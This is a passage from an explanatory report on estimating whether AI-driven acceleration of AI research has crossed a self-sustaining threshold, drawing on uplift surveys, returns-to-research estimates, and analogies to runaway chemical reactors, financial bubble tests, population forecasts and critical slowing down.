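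Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ turns the condition into a ratio, which is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 in this example. If x is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and there is no delay, this ratio equals Burtsev's R_AI, with the AI route corresponding to χa and 1 − φ to σ. The total elasticity and R_AI therefore always give the same answer about whether a loop is above its threshold, but they give different distances from it. Burtsev's version also includes the delay, while Cunningham and colleagues' version is easier to connect to data.

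To make that connection, they combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental hardware into one quantity, research effort. The ratio then becomes a product of three terms.

| Term | What it measures | Value in the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort | 1 |
| Research uplift | Rise in research effort for each extra ECI point | Almost no direct evidence |
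| Capability response | ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7 | 6.5 |

The return to research is estimated from the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. If efficiency has grown steadily, the growth in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of further gains, so the ratio of the two rates measures how much progress a given increase in effort produces. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the ratio 1. The capability response is estimated by comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute.

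### The 15 percent threshold

With those values, the loop reaches its threshold when research uplift is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per ECI point. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and the loop sustains itself if those points double research effort. An uplift of 15 percent per point, compounded continuously, is enough to do that. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

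They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI tools made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift from Claude in a survey about Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Spreading a factor of four over 16 points gives 8.7 percent per point and a loop strength of 0.56.

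Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it is unclear what the respondents' answers meant. The calculation also combines one model's uplift with another model's score, so if Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the uplift per point is lower than 9 percent.

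An engineer's uplift also overstates the uplift to research as a whole, because research needs hardware as well as labour. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour's weight in research effort were also a third, making labour four times as productive would raise total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 2.9 percent per ECI point.

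A higher estimate of algorithmic progress could push the result the other way. The calibration assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year, which covers the whole development process. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, and the 9 percent estimate would put the loop above it.

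Research effort may have been growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use made up a tenth of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, total effort would grow about 4.3-fold a year instead of threefold. With efficiency still tripling, the threshold would rise to about 20 percent.

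The formula for the return to research holds only while efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. A strengthening loop would break that assumption, so the method becomes less reliable as the loop becomes more dangerous. METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before suggests that the assumption may already have failed there. The assumption that efficiency and training compute are interchangeable is also doubtful, because some algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones.

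The 15 percent threshold covers only the algorithmic loop. The slower economic loops add more feedback, so the combined system could accelerate with a lower research uplift. Calculating the combined threshold requires five more elasticities, including how much capability adds to economic output. Cunningham and colleagues leave that calculation for later work. In a METR (2026) note about the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

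### What other uplift figures imply

The same formula can be applied to uplift figures from several other sources. Of the results below, only the fourfold case is Cunningham and colleagues' own. The calculations keep the return to research at 1 and spread each uplift over the same 16 ECI points.

The lowest figure is a private estimate, cited by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that AI speeds up AI research labour by a factor of 1.7. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. The row for merged code is based on the extreme assumption that eight times as much code means eight times as much research.

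| Uplift figure | Factor | Rise per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate cited by AI Futures Project | 1.7 | 3.3% | 0.22 |
| Kwa's lower bound | 2 | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| Anthropic's survey | 4 | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| Merged code counted as research | 8 | 13.0% | 0.84 |
| Needed to reach the threshold | 11.7 | 15.4% | 1.00 |

None of these figures reaches the threshold, and a METR (2026) survey also suggests that it has not been met. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. That increase would meet the 15 percent condition only if models had gained fewer than three ECI points during the year.

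However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect research uplift to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold uplift came in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 17 percent a point, and the loop would already be above its threshold. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the gain from one model to the next.

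METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a first attempt to measure the loop's strength. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

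That speedup would exceed the threshold if it applied to all research effort and the two models were less than 3.8 ECI points apart. If it applied only to labour, and labour had a weight of one third, the models would have to be less than 1.3 points apart. AI is also unusually good at speeding up programs, because a computer can check every attempt. The experiment therefore can't establish how strong the loop is, but it does measure a difference between models, which the formula requires.

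### Returns to software research

Part of the disagreement about the threshold stems from disagreement about how quickly software improvements become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI did all the research and the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

One toy model of the loop starts with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. The doublings get shorter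 only if each one takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

Forethought expresses this as the returns to software research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The central estimates, most of them from Epoch AI, differ widely between fields.

| Field | Returns to software research |
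|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought gives most weight to the estimate for image recognition, which has a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general is much less reliable. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates.

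These figures mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, which multiply the gains from better training, and new abilities, which matter as well as lower costs. With both included, Forethought's best guess was about 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware for their experiments, which AI researchers in the scenario would not have. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to try to estimate how far labour can replace hardware, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

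The final range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With returns of 2, each takes about 30 percent less time than the one before, so if the first took a month, infinitely many doublings would fit into three and a half months.

Forethought's returns correspond closely to the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. If AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of software doubles the effective workforce, the formula's other two terms multiply to 1, so the strength of the loop equals the return to research. While people still do much of the work, the product of those two terms is less than 1, and the fourfold uplift figure puts it at 0.56. Combining 0.56 with Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 gives a loop strength between 0.28 and 1.13. On this evidence, the loop was probably below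 its threshold in 2026, but the uncertainty about returns alone is large enough that it could have been above it.

### What companies could publish

Burtsev found no direct estimates of recursive gain, or of how the transmitted fraction and frontier hardening change as capability grows. He assumes a delay of half a year, which is a plausible guess. No one has measured how much one laboratory's improvements raise another's productivity. Cunningham and colleagues' formula lacks a value for research uplift, and its value for the return to research relies on a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress.

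Companies could fill many of these gaps from their own accounts. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing
- total research spending each year, together with an index of input prices
- how that spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI models for research
- staff numbers, with researchers separate from engineers and broken down by seniority
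- the share of technical advances that AI produced

Data on how much companies spend running AI models for research would be especially useful. If companies spend their money efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much it contributes to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore express research uplift as the share spent on running AI models, multiplied by a factor for how much model quality matters relative to the number of AI workers. Estimates from 2023 put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, the loop would reach its threshold when running AI models took up about half of research spending, while at 0.15 it would fall just short even if they took up all of it. A regulator could track this share from year to year, but no company publishes it.

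Companies have a commercial reason to keep such figures secret. When METR assessed research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Companies could avoid part of this problem by reporting the figures confidentially to a regulator or auditor, but outsiders would then have to trust the resulting estimate.

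### An experiment to measure the missing term

Even with published accounts, research uplift would have to be calculated indirectly. A direct test would extend METR's pilot from one short task to real research. A company would randomly assign comparable teams to successive models, give them the same hardware and starting code, and let them work for several weeks. It would measure how much each team reduced the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level. It would then calculate the ratio of the effort the team with the older model needed to the effort the team with the newer model needed for the same reduction. Dividing the logarithm of that ratio by the difference in the models' ECI scores would give the uplift per point.

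Cunningham and colleagues also propose randomly varying how much labour and experimental hardware teams get, to find out how far one can replace the other. They recognise that this would be expensive. Running the experiment with AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the hardware or both.

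A company could measure frontier hardening by keeping an old model unchanged and giving it the same budget every year to improve that year's training code. If the model found smaller improvements each year, the decline would show how quickly the problems were getting harder. To measure the transmitted fraction, the company could record which of the AI's improvements made it into the next model and how much they still helped there.

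Measuring uplift precisely enough would be hard. Suppose two models are four ECI points apart and the return to research is 1. A loop at its threshold would correspond to a speedup of 1.85, and a loop with a strength of 0.8 to a speedup of 1.64. With models eight points apart, the speedups would be 3.4 and 2.7, which are easier to distinguish. But the wider comparison averages over a longer period of development, so it would be slower to reveal that the loop had recently become stronger.

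## Recognising a runaway from its growth curve: chemical reactors, financial bubbles and population

Measuring the strength of a loop requires a model of how it works and, for AI research, data that companies keep private. Some engineers and economists avoid needing either by looking only at the output, because a runaway process tends to have a recognisable growth curve. Engineers detect runaway reactions in chemical plants this way, with little more than thermometers. Financial economists look for the same pattern in share prices, with less success. In 1960, three researchers fitted a curve to the world's population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

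### Heat production and heat loss in a reactor

Many industrial reactions release heat, and heat makes them go faster. Coolant in a jacket around the reactor carries the heat away. If the reaction releases heat faster than the coolant removes it, the reactor gets hotter, the reaction speeds up and releases even more heat, and the reactor may explode. Runaway reactions caused a quarter of accidents in the French chemical industry, according to a study cited in *Performance of Runaway Detection in a Batch Reactor using Thermal Runaway Criteria* (Kouhili, Vernières-Hassimi and Estel, 2022).

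The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov explained in *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion* (1942) when cooling fails to stop a reactor from overheating. Heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference between the reactor and its coolant, so a reactor 10 degrees hotter than its coolant loses twice as much heat as one 5 degrees hotter. Heat production rises roughly exponentially with temperature. *The Semenov Model* (Binous and Higgins, 2012) shows that the reactor settles at a temperature where heat loss equals heat production. If no such temperature exists, the reactor keeps getting hotter.

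Suppose the reaction's heat output grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 10-degree rise in temperature, and the coolant removes 10 kilowatts for every degree the reactor is hotter than the coolant. If the reaction would produce 30 kilowatts at the coolant's temperature, the reactor settles 4.9 degrees above it, where the reaction produces 49 kilowatts and the coolant removes the same amount. One more degree would add about 4.9 kilowatts to the heat produced and 10 kilowatts to the heat removed, so the loop strength is 0.49 and the disturbance dies away.

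| Heat output at coolant temperature (kW) | Steady lead over coolant (°C) | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 35 | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| 36.8 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 37 | No steady state | – |

The reactor is only 10 degrees warmer than its coolant when it loses its last steady state. To catch this, a fixed temperature limit would have to be very close to the normal operating temperature, and the right limit differs between reactions.

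An engineer who knew the reaction well could calculate the margin. But many plants make small batches of many different products, and modelling each reaction often costs more than it is worth, as Zaldivar and Strozzi point out in their patent, *On-line early warning detection system of runaway initiation using chaos theory techniques*. These plants need an alarm that works without a model of the reaction.

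### Two alarms that need only thermometers

The chemical engineer L. Hub proposed such an alarm in 1978 and later developed it with J. D. Jones. It compares the reactor's temperature, T, with the coolant's, Tc, and fires when two conditions hold at once:

d²T/dt² > 0 and d(T − Tc)/dt > 0

The first condition means the reactor's temperature is rising ever faster (or falling ever more slowly). The second means the reactor is getting hotter relative to the coolant. If the coolant stays at 65 degrees and the reactor goes from 70 to 71 to 73 in successive minutes, both conditions hold and the alarm goes off. The second condition helps prevent false alarms when operators deliberately warm a reactor, which they often do by heating the coolant in its jacket. The reactor's temperature may then accelerate, but the coolant's rises first.

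The alarm's main weakness is noisy temperature readings. If each reading can be off by 0.1 degrees, the estimated change in the rate of rise, which combines three readings, can be off by 0.4. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Thermal Stability Criteria of Hydrogen Peroxide* (Casson, Salzano and Maschio, 2013) found that smoothing over a wider span of readings removed much of the noise but also some of the information. Kouhili and colleagues note that the more engineers filter the signal, the later they detect a fault.

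Some harmless reactions also set off the alarm. In an autocatalytic reaction, the product speeds up the reaction that makes it, so the temperature rises at an accelerating rate even if the cooling system can easily remove the heat. Zaldivar and Strozzi found that the Hub–Jones alarm always fires in such a case unless engineers set minimum values for the two rates. The reaction does contain a feedback loop, but the reactants run out before the loop does any damage. An alarm based on acceleration alone can't distinguish this reaction from a dangerous one.

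Strozzi, Zaldívar and colleagues, in *On-Line runaway detection in batch reactors using chaos theory techniques*, proposed a different test, which they developed on simulated reactor data. Imagine several copies of a reactor with slightly different temperatures and concentrations. In a safe reaction the cooling draws the copies back together. In a runaway the hottest copy reacts fastest and pulls away from the others. On a plot of temperature against concentration, the copies cover a small patch, which shrinks in the first case and grows in the second. The divergence is the patch's growth rate:

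divergence = (1/Δt) × ln(area at t + Δt / area at t)

If the area grows by 20 percent in ten seconds, the divergence is about 0.018 per second. Any positive value triggers the alarm.

A plant has only one copy of its reactor and usually no continuous reading of concentration. The patented method therefore uses three thermometers in different parts of the reactor and pairs each reading with an earlier one from the same thermometer. The three pairs mark out the patch. The earlier temperature can stand in for the missing concentration because a reactor's recent temperatures carry information about how much unreacted material is left. Later versions use only the reactor and coolant temperatures.

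### Lead times and false alarms

The largest set of tests comes from the divergence alarm's developers, Cusco, Zaldívar Comenges and colleagues. *Prevention, Detection and Mitigation of Runaway Reactions* reports no false alarms in about 150 batches recorded at a plant in Italy and 16 at one in Spain, despite noisy signals and frequent interference by operators. In one batch the reaction suddenly accelerated, and the alarm sounded 25 minutes before the end of the record. In deliberate runaways in a 2,500-litre reactor, the alarm gave about 10 minutes more warning than a limit on the rate of temperature rise, but in a two-litre laboratory reactor it gave only about a minute more.

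No false alarms in 166 batches is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 percent. At that rate, a plant running 1,000 batches a year would have about 18 false alarms, each of which might ruin a batch.

However, an independent study, *Numerical and Experimental Comparison of On-line Methods for Detection of Thermal Runaway* (Molga and Lewak, 2012), reports that both alarms very often fire falsely in real equipment. To prevent this with the divergence alarm, engineers have to set limits for each reactor on how far and for how long the signal must rise above zero before the alarm sounds. In one run with such limits, the alarm sounded after 1,000 seconds and the temperature peaked at about 2,300 seconds. That left more than 20 minutes to turn the cooling up to full, add a chemical that stops the reaction or dump the contents into a cold tank. A neural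 network trained to predict the reactor's temperature gave only five minutes' warning.

In Casson and colleagues' experiment, two grams of hydrogen peroxide solution broke down violently after 52 minutes. The Hub–Jones alarm fired at minute 46. A version of the divergence alarm that combined temperature with pressure fired only at minute 52, too late to be useful, because the pressure did not rise until the runaway itself. A second indicator gives no extra warning if it responds only to the runaway.

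Kouhili and colleagues simulated six cooling-system failures. The divergence alarm responded an average of 65 seconds after the failure. An older test, which like the Hub–Jones alarm detects temperature rising at an accelerating rate, took only 38 seconds. But it also gave a false alarm at the start of the reaction, because a normal reaction accelerates then too.

The alarms give usable warning because a reactor's temperature can be read every few seconds, the response takes minutes at most, and engineers can tune the alarm limits using ordinary batches. Engineers can read the curve without a model of the reaction, but they need records of past runs to know what a safe batch looks like in that particular reactor.

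### Testing share prices for explosive growth

A financial bubble also has a feedback loop, in which rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further. Economists cannot measure buyers' enthusiasm directly, so they look for its effect on the price.

In a random walk, the standard model of share prices, each month's price is the previous month's plus a random change. In explosive growth, the previous price is first multiplied by a number slightly above 1, so the rises get larger as the price does. To tell the two apart, economists regress each month's change on the previous month's level:

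change in y(t) = α + β × y(t − 1) + effects of earlier changes + random error

Here y is usually the ratio of prices to dividends, so a price rise justified by higher dividends doesn't count as a bubble. In a random walk β is 0, and in explosive growth it is positive. These tests are called unit-root tests, after the multiplier of exactly 1 in a random walk. Most are left-tailed, meaning they test whether β is so far below 0 that the series must be returning to an average. Bubble tests are right-tailed because they test for a positive β.

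Running the test once over a long record doesn't work well, because a bubble that inflates and bursts looks much like a series that strays from its average and returns. For each month, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, therefore run the test on every window that ends in that month and contains enough data, and keep the largest result. They date the start of a bubble to the first month in which this result exceeds 95 percent of those from simulated random walks, and its end to the month in which it falls back below that level. The procedure uses no later data, so a central bank could run it month by month.

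On monthly data for the S&P 500 index of US shares from 1871 to 2010, the test flags the months before the crashes of 1929 and 1987. It dates the dot-com bubble from November 1995 to August 2001. It also flags early 2009, when shares were near the bottom of a crash, because a steep fall can look explosive too. Some alarms will be due to chance. If the probability of exceeding the alarm threshold is 5 percent in any month, a pure random walk would exceed it in about 84 of the 1,680 months.

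The delay before an alarm depends on how noisy prices are. If a bubble adds 1 percent a month to prices and ordinary monthly changes are around 4 percent, the extra growth takes about 64 months to reach twice its standard error. If ordinary changes are only 1.5 percent, it takes nine months. A real bubble would speed up in the meantime, which would shorten the wait. US share prices rose unusually smoothly in 1995, which helps to explain why the test dates that bubble so early.

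The alarm in November 1995 came more than four years before the market peaked. The S&P 500 was at about 600 that month. It later passed 1,500, and at the bottom of the crash in October 2002 it was still near 780, so an investor who sold at the alarm would have got a lower price than one who sold at the bottom. The test had detected something real, but it did not show how far the rise would go or how much of it would last.

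### Forecasting the date of a crash

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues try to forecast when a bubble will end. Their model supposes that traders imitate one another and that the risk of a crash grows as they do. Traders stay in the market only if prices rise fast enough to compensate them for that risk, so growth accelerates towards a critical time, tc:

ln(price) = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m × cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ)

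B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1. The price stays finite at tc, but its rate of increase becomes infinite. If m is 0.5, a percentage rise that first takes seven months takes five the next time, then three, then one. The cosine adds swings that get closer together, for example with peaks 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before tc. Fitting the curve to past prices gives an estimate of tc, the most likely time for the bubble to end.

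Some forecasts published in advance were impressive. In 2005 Wei-Xing Zhou and Sornette forecast that US house prices would reach a turning point around mid-2006, and they did. On 10 July 2009 Sornette's group forecast that a bubble in Chinese shares would probably end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month.

Other predictions failed. In 2002 Sornette and Zhou expected US shares to keep falling into 2004, but the market reached its low by the end of 2002 and rose strongly in 2003. In 2003 they expected Britain's housing boom to end around the turn of the year, but prices kept rising until 2007.

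These cases show that the model can sometimes locate a turning point to within weeks. They aren't enough to calculate a false-alarm rate, which would require a complete list of forecasts made under fixed rules. The formula has seven adjustable quantities, so it can fit many price histories without a bubble, and a small change in the data can move the estimated turning point, tc, by months.

### Greenspan's objection

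Alan Greenspan chaired the US Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, during the dot-com bubble. In *Economic volatility*, Greenspan (2002) defended the bank's decision not to intervene. He argued that it was very difficult to identify a bubble for certain until it burst, and that he knew of no indicator that convincingly revealed one in advance.

His own figures show the difficulty. Between 1995 and 2000 the price of S&P 500 shares rose from 15 to nearly 30 times the companies' annual earnings. If companies pay out 60 percent of their earnings, the return from dividends falls from 4 to 2 percent. Investors might accept this because they expect earnings to grow 2 percentage points faster forever, because they have become less afraid of losses, or because they are overexcited. All three explanations fit the same price curve, and the first two would be no reason for alarm if investors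 were right. Productivity did rise in the late 1990s, so there was evidence for the optimistic explanation.

Greenspan's second argument, that raising interest rates could not safely stop a bubble, would hold even with a perfect detector. The Federal Reserve had raised rates by 3 percentage points in the year to February 1989 and again in the year from February 1994, and share prices rose after both. He concluded that only an increase sharp enough to cause a substantial contraction would stop a bubble, and the central bank wanted to avoid a contraction. He also argued that a reliable indicator would end bubbles by itself, because investors would see it too and sell. This last argument does not carry over to AI, since a company that saw its research accelerating would not necessarily want to stop.

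Critics answered that Greenspan had known more than he admitted. Gongloff (2002), a reporter for CNN/Money, described evidence from a private research firm that Greenspan had recognised the bubble in the late 1990s and considered acting against it. But suspecting a bubble is much weaker than the certainty he wanted, and he mentioned suspicions in his speech. The disagreement is about how sure a central bank has to be before it acts.

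Some economists identified the housing bubble of the 2000s before it burst. In *The Fed and the Bubble*, Weisbrot pointed out that US house prices had risen over 40 percentage points more than inflation in eight and a half years, and that only speculation could plausibly explain the rise. He was right, but he relied on comparing prices with what could justify them rather than on the shape of the curve. That comparison requires at least a rough model of what houses are worth.

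### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the most famous fit of a runaway curve in *Doomsday* (1960). They collected estimates of the world's population over nearly 2,000 years and found that one formula described them well:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population's percentage growth rate is almost proportional to its size, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, and the researchers put the margin of error at five and a half years. They meant the fit seriously, despite the somewhat humorous title.

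The formula worked because it described a real feedback loop. More people produce more inventions. Inventions such as better tools and crops let the land feed more people, and for most of history people used the extra food to raise more surviving children. The economist Michael Kremer set out this mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and found that it fitted the very long population record well.

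The table compares the formula with later United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth on the curve (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
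| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4 | 1.0 |

The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s, and in the mid-1970s it fell below the rate the formula predicted. The population itself stayed above the prediction for about 20 more years, having exceeded it for more than three decades in total. Comparing only the population with the forecast in 1990 would therefore have suggested that doomsday would come slightly early. On the predicted date, there were about 8.3 billion people.

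Population growth stopped following the curve because one part of the loop reversed. Extra wealth had once led to more people, but as incomes and education improved and fewer children died, parents chose to have fewer children. The earlier data showed no sign of this because the change had barely begun in most of the world. A margin of error calculated from the fit covers only the scatter of points around the curve, not the chance that the process will stop following it.

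### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a runaway in the economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in revised form in 2021. He defined a singularity as a point after which computers and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. He worked out what else would have to change as the economy approached that point, rather than fitting a curve to total output and extrapolating it.

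In this loop, output pays for investment, investment adds capital (machines, buildings and software), and capital produces more output. Labour normally limits the loop, because a second computer is of little use to a worker who already has one. If capital earns 40 percent of income, then in a standard growth model 1 percent more capital produces about 0.4 percent more output, so the loop strength is about 0.4. If computers could easily replace workers, capital's share would climb towards 100 percent and the loop strength towards 1.

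A larger capital share could raise growth substantially. If capital grows at 5 percent a year and labour at 1 percent, output grows at 2.6 percent when capital's share of income is 40 percent and at 4.6 percent when it is 90 percent. The faster growth then pays for more capital.

| Measure | What to expect before a singularity | What Nordhaus found in US data |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rising | No sustained rise |
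| Growth of wages | Rising | No sustained rise |
| Capital relative to output | Growing ever faster | No acceleration |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100 percent | Rising slowly |
| Share of computers and software in all capital | Rising towards 100 percent | Rising slowly |

He also checked whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on information goods as these became cheaper, and found little evidence that they were. Most of the tests were negative, and in the positive ones the trends were too slow for a singularity to be close. The 2021 version kept this conclusion.

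Nordhaus's approach improves on the population forecast because it tests the links in the loop. A comparable check on population would have included births per woman, which were already falling in the richer countries when the world total was still ahead of the curve. But national statistics are a poor early sign of acceleration in AI research, because a few laboratories could double the speed of their research several times before the change showed up in a whole country's productivity or wages. Nordhaus's data also end before companies began using language models widely.

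### When the shape of a curve is enough

The chemical alarms succeed where the methods for bubbles and population struggle, even though all of them look for faster-than-exponential growth or something close to it. This is largely because a plant runs the same reactor hundreds of times, mostly safely, so engineers can find out how often an alarm sounds for no reason. The stock market has had only a handful of great bubbles in a century and a half, and the world's population has only one history, which is too little to tune an alarm threshold.

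The usefulness of a warning also depends on the response available. Ten minutes is enough for a reactor because the operator can flood the jacket with coolant at once, and a false alarm wastes a batch. The four years between the bubble test's first alarm and the stock market's peak were of little use to a central bank that would have had to cause a recession in response to that alarm.

Watching growth rates can improve the chances of recognising a runaway from its curve. In the case of population, the growth rate turned two decades before the level did. But rates are noisier than levels, as the Hub–Jones alarm shows, and the noise has to be averaged out over time. A thermometer read every ten seconds gives 60 readings in ten minutes, whereas measures of AI capability gain a new point only when a company releases a better model. At one informative release a month, 60 readings would take five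 years.

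## Warning signs in fluctuations near a tipping point

A growth curve bends only after a runaway has started. Some ecologists and climate scientists look for an earlier sign in the small random fluctuations of a system that still seems stable. They study tipping points, thresholds at which a slight change in conditions sends a system into a different state that is hard to leave. A clear lake can turn green with algae this way after years in which its average condition hardly changed. As the lake nears the threshold, it should recover more slowly from each disturbance, and its fluctuations should become larger and slower.

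In the cooled chemical reactor, an extra degree takes longer to disappear as the loop gets stronger, because the margin of added cooling over added heat shrinks. At a loop strength of 0.49, an extra degree adds 5.1 kilowatts more cooling than heat. At 0.72 the margin is only 2.8 kilowatts, so the extra degree takes nearly twice as long to disappear. At a loop strength of 1 the margin is zero and the extra degree stays. Operators of nuclear reactors see the same effect as k approaches 1, when the neutron count takes longer to settle.

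### Critical slowing down

Let x be the distance of some quantity, such as the amount of algae in a lake, from its normal level. Random shocks such as storms push x up or down, and the lake recovers at a rate λ:

dx/dt = −λx + random shocks

Without new shocks, a disturbance shrinks to a fraction e^(−λt) of its original size after time t. For readings Δt apart, each deviation is therefore e^(−λΔt) times the previous one, plus the effect of new, independent shocks. The factor e^(−λΔt) is the correlation between successive readings, or autocorrelation.

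The variance, the average squared deviation, follows from a balance. Shocks add a fixed amount σ² to it per unit of time. Recovery removes 2λ times the variance, because a squared deviation shrinks at twice the rate of the deviation itself. The two are equal when

variance = σ² / (2λ)

The table shows what happens as recovery slows, with readings one unit of time apart.

| Recovery rate λ | Time for a disturbance to halve | Correlation between readings | Variance (start = 1) |
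|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 10 |

At the threshold, λ is zero, the correlation reaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) made this pattern, called critical slowing down, widely known as a possible warning for lakes, fisheries, the climate and epileptic seizures. The paper's calculation assumes one shock per reading instead of a continuous stream, so the variance rises 4.8-fold over the same range rather than tenfold.

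These warning signs are appealing because they can be used without knowing the mechanism or the position of the threshold. In a wide class of models, the recovery rate λ starts to fall far from the tipping point and declines smoothly to zero. But the signs can mislead, because larger shocks raise the variance even if λ stays the same, and measurement errors hide part of the correlation.

### Yeast and bass

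The cleanest test used baker's yeast. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar its neighbours have broken down, and a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh sugar solution every day and threw the rest away. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one part in 750, so the yeast had to multiply 750-fold each day to maintain its population.

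The researchers located the tipping point directly by testing eight dilution factors and many starting densities. A dense enough population survived up to a factor of about 1,600, beyond which every population died out. They then let at least 46 populations settle at each level of stress and tracked their fluctuations for five days. The fluctuations began to grow at a factor of about 1,000, well before the tipping point, and their size relative to the population eventually rose more than fourfold. Above 1,200, the time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from under two days to more than a week. A day in salty water also killed populations under high stress, while those under low stress recovered.

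Theory had suggested that fluctuations would become lopsided near the threshold, but this indicator failed. The two indicators based on slower recovery worked, but the test used 46 copies of the same population, each held at constant stress, which people managing a real lake do not have.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) came closer to real conditions by pushing a whole lake towards a new state. The lake was dominated by small fish and had only 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 42 more in three batches over 2008 and 2009. The bass bred and ate the small fish or drove them into the shallows, which changed the numbers of tiny animals that feed on algae. A nearby lake that already had plenty of bass served as a comparison.

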